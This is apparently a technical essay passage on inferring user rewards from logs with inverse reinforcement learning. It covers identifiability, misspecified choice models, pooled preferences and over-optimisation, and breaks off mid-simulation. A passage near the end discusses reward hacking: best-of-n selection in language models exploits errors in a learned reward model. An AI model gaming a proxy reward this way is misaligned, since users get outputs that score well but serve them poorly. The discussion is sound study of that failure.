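Let the discount factor γ be 0.9, and let Φ be 1 for the results page and 0 for every other page. Users get an extra 0.9 when they reach the results page and lose 1 when they leave it. The loss comes one step later, so discounting reduces it to 0.9 and the two cancel. Every session from the start page has the same total discounted reward as before. However, a designer looking at the new reward might conclude that people enjoy results pages.

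**Redistribution** over next states moves reward between the pages that can follow an action while keeping the average the same. If a query brings up pictures three times in four and an article otherwise, the designers could add 1 to the reward for pictures and subtract 3 from the reward for the article without changing the query's average reward.

**Positive scaling** multiplies every reward by the same positive number. This changes the behaviour of a noisily rational user, as doubling the weights did in the toy search engine, but not that of a user who always takes the best action. However, designers rarely know how noisy their users are, and doubling both the reward and the assumed noise leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged.

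| Change to the reward | Do noisily rational users behave the same in the current system? | Do designers rank new versions the same way? |
|---|---|---|
| Potential shaping | yes | yes, if they keep the full form of the reward and the same discount factor |
| Redistribution | yes | not necessarily |
| Positive scaling | only if the noise changes with it | yes |

Shaping is safe because it shifts the expected total by the same amount in every version of the system, provided sessions start on the same pages. It is no longer safe if the designers average the reward over the pages that used to follow each action, because the old transition probabilities then become part of the reward. Scaling can cause problems when the objective includes another term. For example, if the inferred rewards are twice as large as they should be, the penalty for large changes in ISO's neural simulation has half its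 intended weight.

Skalse and colleagues prove that shaping and redistribution are the only changes to a reward function that don't alter noisily rational behaviour, apart from changes to the reward of steps that users never reach. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, Skalse and Abate (2024) add that, within one system, two rewards rank all user policies in the same order exactly when they differ by a combination of shaping, redistribution and scaling. A reward that fits the logs is therefore good enough to plan with as long as the system stays the same.

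Cao and colleagues show that, for any guess about how valuable it is to be on each page, exactly one reward for each page and action would explain the observed behaviour. Take a system with 64 pages and 4 actions, the size of Li and colleagues' simpler simulation. If the reward can depend on both page and action, there are 256 numbers to find. The log provides only three independent probabilities per page, or 192 in all, which leaves 64 free. This is because a user may click for what the click brings at once or for what it makes possible later, and the log doesn't show which.

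### A click that leads to one of two pages

Redistribution can mislead an optimiser even in a tiny system. In one example, a user on the start page can click or quit. A click leads to page A or page B with equal chance, and the session ends there. Quitting is worth 0, and there is no discounting. Users might value A at 2 and B at 0, or A at 0 and B at 2.

A click is worth 1 on average in both cases, so a Boltzmann user clicks 73 per cent of the time in both. Half the clicks in the log end at A because the system chose A half the time. A larger log would make the estimate of the click rate more precise but would not show which page people want.

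Suppose users want B, but the inference returns the reward under which they want A. The optimiser sends every click to A and predicts that each click will have a value of 2, but the true value of a click falls from 1 to 0. A test inside the user model would not catch the mistake, because the model contains the same wrong reward.

Even a small change to the system can cause this problem. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the transition probabilities for an action change at all, then for any expected value, some reward function fits the old behaviour perfectly and gives the action that value under the new probabilities. Suppose the old version sends half of clicks to A and half to B, and the new version sends 60 per cent to A and 40 per cent to B. Rewards of 46 for A and −44 for B average 1 under the old version, so they fit the old log, but they make a click in the new version worth 10.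 Rewards of −54 for A and 56 for B also fit the old log, but they make a click in the new version worth −10.

Such numbers are implausible, and ruling them out narrows the possible rewards. If the designers know that both rewards lie between 0 and 2, the average reward per click in the 60/40 version must be between 0.8 and 1.2. If every click goes to A, the range is 0 to 2. The narrower range is a good reason to change a system in small steps. However, the limit applies to each step separately, so a series of small steps in the wrong direction can still end with every click going to A.

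### When the system's steering looks like taste

The designers in the example have so far used a correct formula and found that more than one reward function fits the log equally well. A formula that ignores the system's own probabilities can make the wrong reward function appear to fit best.

Suppose the system sends 90 per cent of clicks to A and 10 per cent to B, and users like the two pages equally. Li and colleagues print ISO's trajectory formula without the transition probabilities, so the fitted rewards alone have to account for the log:

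exp(r(A)) / exp(r(B)) = 0.9 / 0.1 = 9,

so r(A) exceeds r(B) by ln 9, or about 2.2. The designers would take their own steering for the users' taste. If the optimiser responded by sending 99 per cent of clicks to A, the next round would put the gap at ln 99, about 4.6, and the designers would think that the new log had confirmed the old one.

With the transition probabilities multiplied in, as Cao and colleagues write the formula, the condition becomes

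0.9 exp(r(A)) / (0.1 exp(r(B))) = 9,

which gives r(A) = r(B), and the error is gone. The criticism applies to the formula as Li and colleagues print it. Their code may include the missing term.

Equal rewards are the right answer here, but the corrected formula would give the same answer if users loved A and hated B. They would still arrive at A nine times in ten, because they cannot influence where a click leads. The causal version of maximum entropy IRL handles this better, because under it the log determines only the average value of a click, 0.9 r(A) + 0.1 r(B), and the difference between A and B remains unknown.

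A program still has to return one pair of rewards. If it starts with both rewards at zero and adjusts them step by step to fit the log better, each step changes r(A) nine times as much as r(B), because A follows a click nine times as often. If a click is worth 1, the program stops at about 1.10 for A and 0.12 for B. The designers would again see a preference for A, although the behavioural model is correct and the fit is perfect. Before using an inferred reward, they should check whether other starting points give different rewards that fit equally well.

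### Why simplicity does not settle the matter

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) shows that a designer who doubts the behavioural model cannot identify the reward by learning both from the log and choosing the simplest pair that fits. In the paper, a planner is the rule that turns a person's reward into behaviour. If the planner is unrestricted, every reward fits every log, because one possible planner produces the observed behaviour whatever the reward is.

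Three different accounts predict the same clicks from the user in the first section who opens gossip stories every evening. The user may want gossip and be good at getting it, may want to avoid gossip but reliably do the opposite of what would help, or may want nothing at all and simply behave this way.

Most people would call the first account the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward. To turn the first account into the second, a programmer puts a minus sign in front of the reward and another in front of the planner, which adds almost nothing to the length. The third account is also short. Any account that fits must contain enough information to generate the behaviour, and a programmer who has the behaviour needs only a few more symbols to add "and the reward is zero". It is therefore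 close to the shortest account possible. (These comparisons assume a programming language in which such operations are short, as they are in ordinary ones.)

A realistic account of a person is probably more complex than the degenerate ones, because it would have to include the size of every bias. Armstrong and Mindermann argue this but do not prove it. They cite an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers influenced how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann's point about minus signs does not depend on this claim about complexity, and is more troubling, because an optimiser could end up working directly against the user.

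More data may not help. Logs from other versions of the system can separate A from B when the planner is known, but they can't rule out that a person always acts against their own reward, because such a person would do so in every version. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that designers need normative assumptions about what counts as a plausible reward or as roughly rational behaviour, which they can't get from observation alone. People often agree when they judge what others want, which Armstrong and Mindermann take as a sign that people share such assumptions. Kleinberg and colleagues made one when they treated the preferences of the deliberate system 2 as the user's real ones. Some assumptions may still be better than others, but a designer has to defend them on grounds other than how well they fit the log.

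### Logs from several versions

If the planner is known, the designers can often recover the reward by watching users in more than one version of the system. In the example with pages A and B, they expected that sending every click to A would raise the share of users who click from 73 to 88 per cent. The share would have fallen to 50 per cent instead, which would soon have warned them of a problem. The old log shows that A and B are worth 1 on average, and the new one shows that A is worth 0, so B must be worth 2. The designers need both logs to work this out, but ISO infers each round's reward from fresh sessions, and these include no visits to B.

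Cao and colleagues prove that two versions of a system are enough to determine the reward, up to a constant added to every reward, if the versions differ sufficiently in where actions lead. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) extends the analysis to three versions, and to people who face the same system but discount the future differently. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) gives a procedure for designers who can build any version they like, in which the number of versions needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of states.

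Versions that differ only slightly are of little use for telling reward functions apart. If the second version sent 51 per cent of clicks to A, 73.5 per cent of users would click if they wanted A, and 72.7 per cent if they wanted B. A small error in the behavioural model, or a slow week, could easily hide that difference. This conflicts with the advice to change a system in small steps. Small steps limit the harm a wrong reward can do, but they also make it harder to discover that the reward is wrong.

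Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied which versions to try. Their method first tries each available version in turn, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about the still-uncertain parts of the reward. In simulations with 20 states, 5 actions and 10 versions, they inferred rewards from 100 sessions and measured the worst loss over 1,000 versions they had not used. When some of the 10 versions were much more alike than others, the loss was 0.24 with sessions from a single version, 0.20 when they took the versions in turn, and 0.14 with their method, or 0.13 without its first phase. When the versions were about equally different, taking them in turn worked nearly as well as choosing (0.032 against 0.029), and both were far better than using a single version (0.18).

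In a second experiment, the method often picked mazes in which the simulated user could not reach any goal. The user then wandered at random, which showed that no reachable square was worth more than another. A search engine's designers might likewise learn a lot from a version in which users can't find what they need, but real people would have to use it.

Villin and colleagues also prove that more sessions from the tested versions cannot remove all of the error if a new version depends on some aspect of the reward that none of the tested versions reveals. Their guarantees cover small systems and rewards that are weighted sums of known features. The guarantees also require that users have the same reward in every version and respond to each version as the behavioural model predicts.

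The designers also need to know how much users discount the future. In a toy problem with two observed users, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Multiple Planning Horizons* (2024) found that for every pair of assumed discount factors, some reward reproduced both users' behaviour exactly. About 40 per cent of these rewards generalised poorly to new tasks. If the designers adjusted the discount factors to fit two logs perfectly, the fit is therefore weak evidence that the reward is correct.

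### Random exposure, simpler rewards and direct questions

Randomising what users see does not always reveal what they prefer. The system that sent clicks to A or B with equal chance was already random, yet the designers could not tell from its log which page users wanted. Random exposure ensures that users reach every page and that the designers know the transition probabilities, which guards against mistaking the system's steering for users' preferences. But the designers also have to let users act on their preferences, for example by offering labelled links to both pages and randomising only the order. With quitting still possible, 79 per cent of users would then choose A if they wanted A, compared with 11 per cent if they wanted B.

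Another option is to allow only simple rewards. Skalse and colleagues point out that redistribution disappears if the reward cannot depend on the next page. This restriction also leaves less room for shaping. If the reward depends only on the current page, the system with 64 pages has 64 unknowns instead of 256, and the log still supplies 192 numbers. Cao and colleagues show that this is enough only if the available actions differ enough in where they lead. In the example with A and B, the rewards already depended only on the page, but a user with two actions faced three outcomes (A, B or leaving), and no action made A more likely than B. If users have only one possible action, watching them reveals nothing about what they want.

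A simple reward can also be wrong, since the same document may be worth less to someone who had to reword the query six times to find it. The designers can partially check for this with the log, because 64 page rewards often cannot reproduce 192 observed numbers. If no set of page rewards fits, at least one of the designers' assumptions is false. If some set does fit, the assumption of a simple reward has passed this check, although a more complicated reward may fit just as well.

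Asking people is the most direct remedy, and a single well-chosen question could settle whether users prefer A or B. Skalse and colleagues prove that if users compare pairs of session fragments and make mistakes in the way the Boltzmann rule predicts, unlimited answers determine the reward of every possible step. The mistakes are useful because designers can infer how much better A is from the share of people who choose it. If everyone answered without error, the designers would learn only the order. They might know that users prefer A to C and C to B, but not whether users prefer an even chance of A or B to getting C for certain. However, the proof depends on the exact pattern of mistakes and on far more answers than most platforms get.

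In a simulation by Li and colleagues, where each action could lead to any of 32 pages, ISO raised users' expected reward from 1.50 to 4.21 when it received an exact score for every session. When it had to infer the reward from the behaviour of optimal users, it reached only 2.45. Where each action could lead to only two pages, both approaches eventually reached the same level. Li and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of learning from so many possible sessions, so it may not arise because several reward functions fit the same logs. They also say that accurate scores are expensive to obtain from real users.

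## What happens when the model of user choice is wrong

Suppose a learning site offers a user a quick video, worth 1 now, or a course worth 2 that pays off three steps later. The user's discount factor is 0.7 per step, so they value the course at 2 × 0.7³ = 0.686 when choosing, and pick the video. Designers who assume a discount factor of 0.95 would expect the user to choose any course worth more than 1.17, so they would conclude that this course is worth less than that.

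If the user is noisily rational, the designers get an exact value for the course, but it is further from the truth. This user takes the course 42 per cent of the time, and with the wrong discount factor the designers would infer that it is worth 0.80. Their model would fit the log perfectly, and more sessions would only make them more confident in this wrong value. If they could then offer either item without delay, they would offer the video, which is worth 1 to the user, instead of the course, which is worth 2.

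A behavioural model is misspecified when it differs from how users really choose. The designers in the previous section could not determine the reward even though they knew how users choose. In this section their model of user choice is wrong, and they cannot tell this from the log.

### Errors that leave no guarantee

Skalse and Abate treat a behavioural model as a function that takes a reward and returns a policy. The designers assume one such function, f, while users follow another, g. The designers observe the policy that g produces from the users' true reward, and look for a reward from which f would produce the same policy. Skalse and Abate call f ε-robust to misspecification with g if four conditions hold:

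1. Whenever f applied to one reward and g applied to another give the same policy, the two rewards are at most ε apart.
2. Whenever f gives the same policy for two rewards, those rewards are also at most ε apart.
3. The function f can produce every policy that g can produce.
4. The functions f and g differ.

The first condition means that the designers' answer is within ε of the truth, whatever the users' reward is. The second requires that the method would have worked if f had been right. The third ensures that designers never observe behaviour that is impossible under their model. The fourth only keeps the terminology sensible.

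The definition needs a distance between rewards, and Euclidean distance is a poor choice because it can be large when two rewards rank policies alike and small when they don't. Doubling a reward can move it a long way without changing how it ranks policies. A reward that is tiny everywhere is close to its own negative, even though the two rank all policies in opposite orders. Skalse and Abate use a distance called STARC, which removes differences due to shaping and redistribution, rescales both rewards to length 1 and halves the Euclidean distance between them. It is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike and 1 if they rank them in opposite orders. A reward that ranks all policies equally is 0.5 away from any reward that does not. If the STARC distance between two rewards is small, optimising one can cause only a small loss under the other, relative to the most a user could gain or lose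 in that system.

Skalse and Abate prove that if designers assume even a slightly wrong discount factor, they have no guarantee that the inferred reward is within ε of the true one under this distance, for any ε below 0.5. The result covers optimal users, Boltzmann users and the maximum causal entropy model, in any system where actions affect what happens next.

Suppose designers assume a discount factor of 0.90. Potential shaping would let them add 900 to the reward for reaching a course's enrolment page and subtract 1,000 from the reward for the lesson one step later, without changing how well the reward fits the log. But if users discount by 0.89, the 1,000 counts for 890 instead of 900, so the altered reward makes the route through the enrolment page worth 10 more. Larger additions can produce a difference of any size, however close the two discount factors are. In the extreme, two rewards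 that fit the log equally well are a distance of almost 1 apart, so at least one of them must be about 0.5 or more from the true reward.

Skalse and Abate prove the same result for an error in the transition function. Users act on how they expect a system to respond, even when its designers know that it responds differently. Suppose a new filter finds the right document nine times in ten, but users remember the old filter and expect three times in ten. If the document is worth 2 to them, they value the filter at 0.6 and compare that with, for example, 1 for scrolling. Designers who assume that users know the true odds would divide 0.6 by 0.9 and infer that the document is worth 0.67. An optimiser that keeps changing the system is especially prone to this error, because users' expectations are out of date after every release.

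A third theorem concerns small deviations in behaviour of any kind. A Boltzmann user who values page A at 0.01 more than page B clicks A 50.25 per cent of the time, and a user with the opposite taste does so 49.75 per cent of the time. A slight disturbance could make either user look like the other. This example is less alarming than it sounds, because the user loses only 0.01 of value per click, even though the confusion is the largest possible error under STARC.

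*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) shows that errors in the noise level rescale the inferred reward without changing the ranking. This holds only if the noise is the same on every page. If people choose carefully at a checkout and carelessly in a feed, a model with one noise level makes them look almost indifferent to what the feed contains.

The 2023 paper also shows that, if designers want only the best policy for the current system, the Boltzmann model tolerates any pattern of user mistakes as long as users take the best action more often than any other. The model that assumes perfectly optimal users tolerates no error. At the time, Skalse and Abate thought a slightly wrong discount factor would presumably leave the ranking of policies similar, but their later theorem shows that this is not guaranteed.

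### When a better model gives a better reward

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more hopeful conclusion, but begin with a negative result of their own. They assume that the reward depends on parameters θ, which designers estimate by maximum likelihood. For any log and any assumed model, they construct a person who behaves almost exactly as the model predicts and whose most likely actions are the logged ones, but whose true parameters are far from the estimate.

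Hong and colleagues construct a person who is strongly biased towards the logged actions and almost no others. In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and θ determines whether high or low numbers are better. The log contains a single choice of 1, so the designers infer that the person likes high numbers. In fact the person likes low ones but greatly overvalues a tiny range around 1. Hong and colleagues argue that real people are unlikely to have biases that match the log so closely. The construction also needs continuous actions, such as how long to watch a video, because the bias could not be confined to such a small part of a short list of buttons.

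Their positive result assumes strong log-concavity. Roughly, this means that the logarithm of each action's probability, plotted against the reward parameters, curves downwards everywhere by at least some amount c. An action that becomes less attractive as a parameter rises can't then become attractive again. The bound is

expected squared error in θ ≤ (2/c) × D,

where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts choices made according to another. Here it compares the assumed choice probabilities with the real ones, at the true reward, averaged over the pages users visit.

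The bound follows from how well each reward fits the log under the assumed model. The true reward fits imperfectly, and D measures the shortfall. The inferred reward fits at least as well as the true one, but its advantage can't exceed D. When c is large, the fit worsens steeply on either side of the best value, so two rewards that fit almost equally well must be close together.

In the course example, if the designers had known that the course was worth 2, their model would have predicted that 67 per cent of users would take it, but only 42 per cent did. The divergence D is therefore 0.13. If the value must lie between 0 and 2, c is about 0.14, and the bound on the squared error is 1.8. The actual squared error is 1.44, because the designers inferred 0.80 instead of 2. With a guarantee of this kind, the error shrinks as the model improves, but it can still be large. For example, if the designers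 had assumed a discount factor of 0.72, they would have inferred 1.84. Because the bound applies to the squared error, designers must cut the divergence to a quarter of its size to halve the guaranteed error.

Hong and colleagues also bound the divergence itself in terms of the error in the discount factor or in the user's beliefs about the system. These bounds can be very loose. In the course example, the discount-factor bound is 133, about a thousand times the actual divergence.

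They tested the relationship in three small grids, where a simulated person could stop at a nearby waypoint worth 1 or go on past lava to a goal worth 3. The designers knew everything except the value of the goal. Some simulated people underestimated the 30 per cent chance of slipping in an unintended direction, and others discounted future rewards too heavily. As these biases grew, so did the divergence and the error in the inferred value, without sudden jumps. The results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game about steering a craft to a landing pad, where the only unknown was the pad's horizontal position.

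To test this with real behaviour, Hong and colleagues collected Lunar Lander games from ten people, who tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. They trained a program to imitate the pooled games and treated it as the true human policy. They then mixed this policy in increasing proportions into a model that had assumed near-perfect play, and the estimate of the landing pad's position improved steadily. The result is informative because the estimate did not collapse when the assumed model differed slightly from the true one, whereas it was bound to be good when the two were the same.

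### Why the two results are compatible

Skalse and Abate ask whether designers can rely on inference for every possible reward, so a single bad pair of rewards defeats the guarantee. They acknowledge that inference might still work for most rewards. Hong and colleagues ask how large the average error is over the logs that one group of users might produce.

The number of unknowns matters even more. In every experiment by Hong and colleagues, and in the course example, the designers had one number to infer, so they could not add 900 in one place and subtract 1,000 in another. Skalse and Abate acknowledge in their 2023 paper that their result on discounting may not hold if designers know that only one step carries any reward.

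Hong and colleagues also assume that only one reward fits the log best, and describe ambiguity as a separate problem. Strong log-concavity makes much the same assumption, because if two rewards produce identical behaviour, the fit is flat between them and c is zero. Skalse and Abate object to this and call log-concavity "a rather opaque condition". They also object to the squared distance, since two rewards can have similar parameters and still rank policies in opposite orders. These are fair criticisms of the bound as a general reassurance, but neither paper measures how often the bad cases arise.

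When a designer has a few well-understood features, plausible limits on their weights and behaviour that responds clearly to each feature, the situation is closer to the one Hong and colleagues studied, and improving the behavioural model should help. If the reward is a neural network with a separate value for every page and action, the negative theorems apply almost in full, and a good fit is weak evidence that the inferred reward is right. In both cases, how far ahead users look and what they expect the system to do deserve attention before the exact level of noise.

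Neither result guarantees that a redesigned system will be good for users. Hong and colleagues chose not to bound performance because they did not know the new environment and could not rule out one that amplifies a small error in the reward. Even with a correct behavioural model, designers would face the ambiguity described in the previous section.

Large-scale IRL has nevertheless worked. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe a Google Maps project that fitted a reward with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24 per cent. They believe it is the largest published real-world use of the method. The drivers can't have matched the behavioural model exactly, so a misspecified model can still give useful results. But Google was recommending routes on roads that people already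 used, and an inferred reward has to be much more reliable when designers use it to change the system itself.

### Known and unknown biases

A user's bias can even help designers infer what the user wants, if they know what the bias is. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, simulated people with eight kinds of irrationality, including short-sightedness, optimism, loss aversion and overconfidence in controlling chance events. They generated 20 random decision problems with 10 states, 2 actions and 64 possible rewards, and calculated how much the simulated behaviour revealed about the true reward to someone who knew the bias. For every kind except loss aversion, some degree of bias made behaviour more informative than perfect rationality did.

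A rational person may do the same thing under many different rewards. In a driving simulation, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars however much they cared about speed. A driver who planned only three steps ahead pulled out to overtake if they cared enough about speed, and merged otherwise. With four possible rewards, the three-step driver's behaviour supplied about half the information needed to identify the right one, while the seven-step driver's supplied almost none.

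Designers who did not know about the bias and treated these people as noisily rational drew poor conclusions. These were sometimes worse than if the designers had ignored the behaviour and kept their initial guess, because the wrong model made them confident in a wrong estimate. In Chan and colleagues' example, which resembles the choice between the video and the course, a person who plans only four steps ahead walks to a small nearby reward because the large one is more than four steps away. An observer who assumes noisy rationality concludes that the person doesn't much want the large one.

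An approximate model was often enough to avoid the worst results. Designers who knew the kind of bias but misjudged its strength usually did better than those who assumed noisy rationality. So did designers who modelled short-sightedness as heavy discounting when the person really stopped planning after a fixed number of steps. These findings suggest that it is worth allowing for short-sightedness even roughly, but they come from problems with few possible rewards. Chan and colleagues used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward, so they could not have checked what they inferred from real people.

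### Options the user never saw

Every model of choice also assumes a choice set, the options the user chose from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys an expensive packet of peanuts because it has flashy packaging and they didn't notice the cheaper, larger packet beside it. An observer who assumes the shopper considered both packets will infer that the shopper prefers flashy packaging, higher prices and fewer peanuts.

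On a video site, a wrong assumption about which options the user considered can reverse the inferred preference. Suppose a user who wants a short video notices only a 40-minute video and a 60-minute one, and picks the 40-minute one. If the designers think the user chose among videos of 10, 20 and 40 minutes, the user seems to have picked the longest. The designers would infer that the user likes long videos and show more of them.

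Freedman and colleagues simulated such errors in four grids, where reaching the goal was worth 2. They measured regret, the return lost compared with inference from the correct choice set, so negative regret means the error happened to help.

| Did the person have the best option? | Assumed choice set | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | too small | 0.04 |
| Yes | too large | −0.04 |
| Yes | partly overlapping | −0.001 |
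| No | too large | 0.23 |
| No | partly overlapping | 2.06 |

The median regret was zero in every row, so most errors did not change what the program did next. The average in the last row reflects a few cases with very high regret, the worst being 24.7. In these cases, the person chose the best option from a bad set, and that option was the worst in the assumed set, as in the video example.

Freedman and colleagues suggest that designers should err towards assuming a large choice set. In the video example, this would mean including the 60-minute video that the user passed over, which would weaken the evidence that the user loves long videos. But a large set can also mislead, as the example of the shopper with the peanuts shows. Website designers can do better by recording what was on the screen. *The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025), a study of demand on Netflix, models what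 people choose to watch using the set of recommendations that each user observed. But a user may not notice a title that is on the screen. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (2025) works on this problem by estimating biases in people's attention from what they do.

Users' choices can also look like mistakes when users know things that the log lacks, such as a friend's recommendation or a price in another tab. Benac, Hüyük and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Potential Observation Missingness in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the smallest change to the recorded observations that would make a person's actions look optimal. They focus mainly on medical records, but designers could use the same calculation on logs. If a small and plausible change would explain the apparent errors, the log is probably missing something that users could see.

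Rawat and Rust explain that economists use the same choice formula as IRL but usually interpret the randomness as information that the observer lacks. Suppose a log shows users choosing equally often between two pages, and the designers are considering removing one. The log would look the same whether the randomness came from mistakes or from reasons the designers can't see. If it consists of mistakes, users lose nothing when either page is removed. If it reflects unseen reasons, each user was picking the page that suited them at that moment, and users lose about 0.69 per choice, in the units of the reward.

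### One reward for people with opposite tastes

The models so far describe a single user, but designers usually fit them to everyone's sessions at once. Suppose half the users of a search engine value a page of pictures at 2 and an article at 0, while the other half value them the other way round. Both groups value a page that mixes the two at 1.2. If all three are on offer and users follow the Boltzmann rule, pictures get 36 per cent of the clicks in the pooled log, articles 36 per cent and the mixed page 28 per cent.

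Designers who treat these clicks as the choices of one typical user would infer that the mixed page is worth 0.23 less than either of the others. If the engine had to show everyone the same page, they would rule out the mixed one. Yet users get 1.2 on average from the mixed page and 1 from either of the others. The designers would rank the best page for showing to everyone last, because few people have it as their first choice. An engine that learned which group each user belonged to could give everyone 2.

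If one group of users is larger, the pooled reward favours its preferences. When three quarters of users prefer pictures and only the two pure pages are on offer, 69 per cent of clicks go to pictures. The optimiser would then send everyone to pictures, and the other quarter would get nothing they prefer. An optimiser using Li and colleagues' museum data could fail children in the same way.

Designers can detect pooling if they can link a user's sessions. In a single-user model, past choices do not help to predict the next one once the page is known. In the example with equal groups and the two pure pages, someone who chose pictures last time will do so again 79 per cent of the time, while the pooled model predicts 50 per cent. (A habit could produce the same pattern, so designers should also check whether it holds across different tasks.)

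Learning a separate reward for each group fixes the inference but doesn't settle whom to favour when the system has to treat everyone alike. Hong and colleagues note that reward learning does not specify whose reward to learn or how to combine different people's values. In their experiment they pooled data from ten people, which was reasonable because all ten were trying to land on the same pad.

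### Testing and repairing the behavioural model

The usual way to test a predictive model is to see whether it predicts sessions held back from training. If those sessions came from the same version of the system, this test would not have revealed the mistake about the course, because the designers' model correctly predicted that 42 per cent of users would take it.

A better test is to predict the effect of a change to the interface before making it. Suppose the designers reorganise the course so that its reward comes after one step instead of three. Using a discount factor of 0.95 and a value of 0.80, they would expect 44 per cent of users to take it, but 60 per cent would. About a hundred choices would usually be enough to notice the difference. Economists judge their models by similar standards because they often want to predict the effects of untried policies. Rawat and Rust give the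 example of Denmark, where taxes on new cars had long been so high, and had varied so little, that researchers could not estimate the effect of a cut directly from past data.

The designers can also use the two versions to correct their mistake. The shares of users who take the course imply that it counts for 0.686 at a delay of three steps and 1.4 at a delay of one. Dividing the first by the second gives 0.49, the square of the discount factor, so the factor is 0.7 and the course is worth 2.

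But this calculation assumes that people discount by the same proportion at every step. Skalse and Abate note that a large body of behavioural research suggests hyperbolic discounting describes people better. In that model, a reward t steps away is worth 1/(1 + kt) of its immediate value, so value falls steeply at first and then more slowly. With k = 1.09 and a course worth 2.92, the model reproduces both logs exactly. The two models' values for the course therefore differ by almost half, and there is no evidence yet to choose between them.

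The designers can compare the models' predictions for versions they have not yet tried. At a delay of two steps, the first model predicts 49.5 per cent and the second 48.0 per cent, which would be hard to tell apart. With no delay, they predict 73 and 87 per cent. It therefore helps to fit several behavioural models and look for the version on which their predictions differ most. If no practical version separates them, the designers can at least check whether a planned change looks good under all of them. Even the most accurate model describes only how people choose. As with impulsive use, it does not show whether someone who discounts by 0.7 would endorse that impatience on reflection.

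Some researchers try to learn the behavioural model from data. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) jointly estimates users' preferences and the distribution of noise in their choices from recommender logs. On synthetic data, it worked under a range of choice models. It avoids Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result by assuming that users choose by utility plus noise, so the only part of the behavioural model it learns is the noise distribution. If users regularly acted against their own interests, the method would not detect it.

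*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) allows for more general kinds of behaviour, and learns from examples how behaviour relates to reward. The examples must come from people who behave in the same way as those the method will be used on. Someone also has to know the true rewards of the people in the examples, which is the difficulty that Chan and colleagues identified. If designers infer these rewards from surveys or other behaviour, they also need a model of how people answer surveys or act in those other settings. Skalse and Abate report that an earlier attempt to learn biases from behaviour, by Shah and colleagues in 2019, met significant practical challenges.

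Developers train chat assistants on people's judgements of which response is better, and biases in those judgements raise a related problem. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) varies the assumed level of noise from one judgement to the next, and gives a judgement less weight when it seems to result from a known bias. Earlier methods adjusted the noise for a whole scenario, so they also discounted judgements from people who had not shown the bias. The paper's approach depends on recognising the bias.

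*From Observation to Intervention* (2026) studies users with confirmation bias, who play down bad experiences and stay close to what they already expected. It proves that no amount of passively logged data can distinguish this bias from ordinary belief updating. A standard learning algorithm may then keep choosing an inferior option forever, so users' losses grow in proportion to time. Deliberately changing the rewards users receive can reveal the bias if it depends on their beliefs, because biased and unbiased users respond differently. This does not always work for a distortion that is the same whatever the user believes.

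Villin and colleagues, whose method chooses which versions of a system to observe, also consider users who depart from the assumed model. Their guarantees still hold, but with an added error proportional to how far users fall short of optimal behaviour under that model. Trying more versions therefore does not remove the error from misunderstanding how people choose.

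## How far to optimise against an estimated reward

Suppose a search engine's designers generate several candidate results pages for each query and show the one with the highest inferred reward. A page can score highly because it is good or because the estimate is too high, and picking the top score favours pages of both kinds. Economists call this the winner's curse, after auctions in which the highest bidder has often overestimated what the item is worth. The more candidates the designers compare, the more likely they are to pick one whose score is much too high.

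Such errors don't always make users worse off. If true values and errors follow the same bell curve, half of the top-scoring page's apparent advantage is real, and comparing more pages keeps helping. Errors concentrated among the highest scores are more serious. For example, an estimate that scores pages from 0 to 1 could be exactly right for 95 per cent of them, while the top 5 per cent are clickbait that users value at 0.

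| Candidates compared | Average estimate | Average true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.91 | 0.52 |
| 20 | 0.95 | 0.32 |
| 50 | 0.98 | 0.07 |

As the number of candidates grows, the estimated reward keeps rising, but the true value peaks at four. Continuing past that peak is over-optimisation. With 14 or more candidates, users would be better off with a page picked at random.

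*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) studies the same procedure in chat assistants, where it is called best-of-n. The assistant writes n answers, and a reward model, a network trained to predict people's judgements, picks one. According to the paper's main theorem, as n grows, the true reward either moves in one direction throughout or has a single turning point. This is correct if the true value rises with the estimate up to some score and falls beyond it, as in the example. But the paper states the theorem for any bounded true reward, which is too broad. Suppose pages ranked between 0.5 and 0.6 or between 0.99 and 0.995 are worth 1 to users, and all others are worth 0. The average true value is then 0.12 with two candidates, 0.05 with ten, 0.24 with a hundred and 0.01 with a thousand. Designers who stopped at the first fall would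 miss the higher peak, although only an unusual pattern of errors would produce such a peak.

### ISO in a small simulated system

In the simpler of their two simulations, Li and colleagues generated 40 systems for each setting, all with 64 states and 4 actions. A random quarter of the states had a reward of 1, and the rest had 0. Each action could lead to 32, 8 or 2 next states. Each of the roughly 100 rounds used 15,000 sessions of 30 to 40 steps. They measured the discounted true reward that an optimal user could expect.

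For comparison, they ran ISO with the oracle reward, which is the true reward, recovered here from an exact score for every session. They also corrupted the logs. In some runs, a share of the sessions came from an adversarial user, who took the actions an optimal user was least likely to take. In others, users had a set probability of failing to take the best action. The percentages in the table, which are not in the paper, give the share of the oracle reward's gain that ISO achieved with an inferred reward.

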